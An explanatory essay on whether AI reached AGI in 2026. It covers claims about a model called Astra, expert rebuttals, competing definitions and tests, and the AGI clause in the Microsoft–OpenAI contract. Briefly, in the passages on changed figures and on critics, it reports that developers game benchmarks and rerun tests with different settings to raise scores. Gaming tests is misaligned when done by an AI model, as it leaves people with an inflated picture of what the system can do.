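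Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, writing "AGI has arrived" on September 6 as he congratulated OpenAI. He was replying to a claim that Abilene, Texas, was the birthplace of AGI, made by the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to supply 400,000 more chips. The Next Web notes that these interests don't make the claim false.

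Huang had already said in March that "AGI has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. If he was right, AGI did not arrive with Astra in September.

Neither man named a test. The Next Web reports that Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but the AGI Society found no particular definition in either man's statement. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase leaves open which humans and which tasks it means, so the difference between the two accounts matters little.

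The AGI Society, which runs a conference on AGI research, tried to supply the missing tests. It began by stating that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It then compared Astra's published results with tests proposed over the past 75 years, including Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, a test in which a robot earns a university degree, and benchmarks for robots and driverless cars. The comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence.

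Astra's results were uneven on the tests that OpenAI did run. It scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on business workflows with many steps. Astra also checked a Navier–Stokes proof, but a more capable internal model found it, and the AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems achieved together. A company might reasonably claim that its models form one general system, but it would then have to test the combined system.

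Some of the published figures changed. Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, not 99.9%. After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's stated hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0%, then back again. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed the practice of rerunning tests with slightly different settings in search of a higher score. Changes this small would matter mainly to a definition with a strict pass mark.

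Most of the experts who responded rejected the claim or withheld judgement. ARC Prize said it was not calling Astra an AGI. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would matter under a definition that requires "all" tasks, but hardly under one that requires "most". Johnson didn't believe that Astra was an AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a better reason for withholding judgement than for concluding that Astra isn't an AGI.

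Investors were unimpressed too, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

### The argument that AGI was already here

Some researchers had accepted the conclusion before Astra existed. In the *Nature* essay from earlier in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of competence, which people normally judge in one another from behaviour. They say it can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, and it doesn't require a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. They think language models show this competence by holding conversations, passing exams in many subjects and solving problems at expert level.

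Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date earlier still, telling Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although barely articulate. He separates generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. That would reduce the list of tests to one item. In people, however, some other abilities can survive without language, since some who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. The suggestion therefore depends on how language models work, and on whether their skill with words extends to everything else.

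Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that claims like the one in *Nature* confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. They say this flexibility has historically been central to the idea of AGI. Goertzel's book gives this some support, since it described systems that could learn to handle problems unknown to their builders. They also argue that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. This objection is weaker against a task-based definition, under which how a system works matters only as evidence of how it will do on untested tasks.

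Other critics want faster learning or more originality. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Goertzel finds that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Chen and colleagues could accept both observations and still call the system generally intelligent, because their standard requires neither efficient learning nor unusual creativity.

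### Did the critics move the goalposts?

When a machine passes a test and people still refuse to call it intelligent, its supporters often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Marcus. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on ten mental abilities, but in September he pointed to the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester says several of these tasks look more like superintelligence.

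That is a fair complaint about how hard the tasks are, but Marcus didn't invent them in response to Astra. They date from December 2024, about ten months before the definition and 20 months before Astra's release. The definition's website has no score for Astra, so Astra's supporters haven't shown that it passes the easier standard either.

The critics' usual defence is that a test was only ever a proxy for general intelligence, and a proxy can lose its value. Suppose an expert thinks a system has a 10% chance of being general. If general systems pass a test 95% of the time and narrow ones pass 5% of the time, a pass should raise the expert's estimate to 68%. If developers then learn to build narrow systems that pass 60% of the time, a pass should raise the estimate only to 15%. An expert who gives the test less weight for this reason has kept the same standard for general intelligence.

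The Winograd schemas test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine must say what "it" is. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Hector Levesque, who devised the test, and his colleagues Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern expected that success would require common sense. By 2019 language models were scoring over 90%. That year other researchers released WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar problems, filtered to remove accidental clues. A model that scored 90% on the original problems scored 79% on the new ones, while people scored 94%. The filter itself caused some of the drop, because it removed problems that models found easy. Even so, when Davis and Morgenstern, with Marcus and others, declared the challenge defeated in a 2022 paper, they did not conclude that machines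 had common sense.

Critics who use this defence need independent evidence that the system is narrow. If they infer narrowness from the fact that a machine passed, they have assumed their conclusion. Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary with each advance to keep machines on the other side, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. Critics and companies can both have motives for their verdicts.

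Dated statements help distinguish the two explanations. ARC Prize had warned before Astra that a top score would not prove AGI, so the result did not change its position. It also matters whether the same people changed their minds. If one researcher proposes a test and another rejects the result, the field seems to have changed its standard even though neither researcher has.

Fresh tasks of the same kind provide stronger evidence. If a system does as well on them as on the originals, and does well in the real work the test was supposed to predict, critics who still reject the conclusion need another reason. If its performance falls sharply, the test was a poor proxy. Critics should also apply their standard to people, because a requirement that most educated adults would fail cannot be a requirement for human-level intelligence.

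By these standards, chess and the Winograd schemas were poor proxies, because the machines that mastered them could do little else. The Turing test is harder to judge, because GPT-4.5, which passed it, could also write software, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. Critics can still deny that it matched people at every kind of task, but it would be hard to call it as narrow as a chess program.

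### One claim and six approaches

Aguilera Briones published a framework called DAF-AGI in June 2026 to study how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI. It grades definitions on whether they can be tested, how much breadth they require, what they specify about autonomy, whom they compare machines with, and how stable they are over time. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, and who may certify or revise it.

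The study then applies different definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. No particular person made the claim in those words, and the evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

| Approach | What it measures | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | success on tasks | yes, for anyone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
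| Economic | replacement of human labour | undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Levels of AGI | breadth and skill | no, the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | a profile of mental abilities | no, because of serious gaps |
| Learning | efficiency on new tasks | no, because of low ARC-AGI-2 scores |
| Deflationary | nothing, since it rejects a single definition | no verdict |

Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". A machine can fairly easily beat such a person at many separate tasks, but matching that person's whole range of abilities is much harder. Aguilera Briones allows that the stricter definitions may set the bar too high. If they do, supporters of the claim should argue openly for a looser one.

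The grades are tentative because one author chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. An alternative grouping of the definitions gave a similar result, but the same author devised it. The differences between the verdicts are more secure, since they follow mainly from published results and from what each definition measures. New results can still change them. Models have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so the reason for the negative verdict in the learning row no longer holds.

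### AGI in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Researchers can leave such disagreements open, but Microsoft and OpenAI need to know whether AGI has been reached because payments between them depend on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's public definition of AGI was the one in its Charter. At first, only OpenAI could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

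A later agreement reportedly added a financial condition. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which cites The Information, the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the agreement to 2023 and quotes a version that refers to the *ability* to generate those profits.

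Profits are easier to check than most human work, but they are a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people bought it, and a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The reference to ability also brings back some of the original difficulty, because someone would have to judge what a system could earn before it had earned it.

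In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would no longer have the final say on whether it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended the revenue-sharing agreement. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to expire in 2030. The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. Willison records that in February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

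Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents contain no explanation of the change and don't show whether the panel still has a role. Under the published terms, at least, Brockman's statement in September did not change what either company owed the other.
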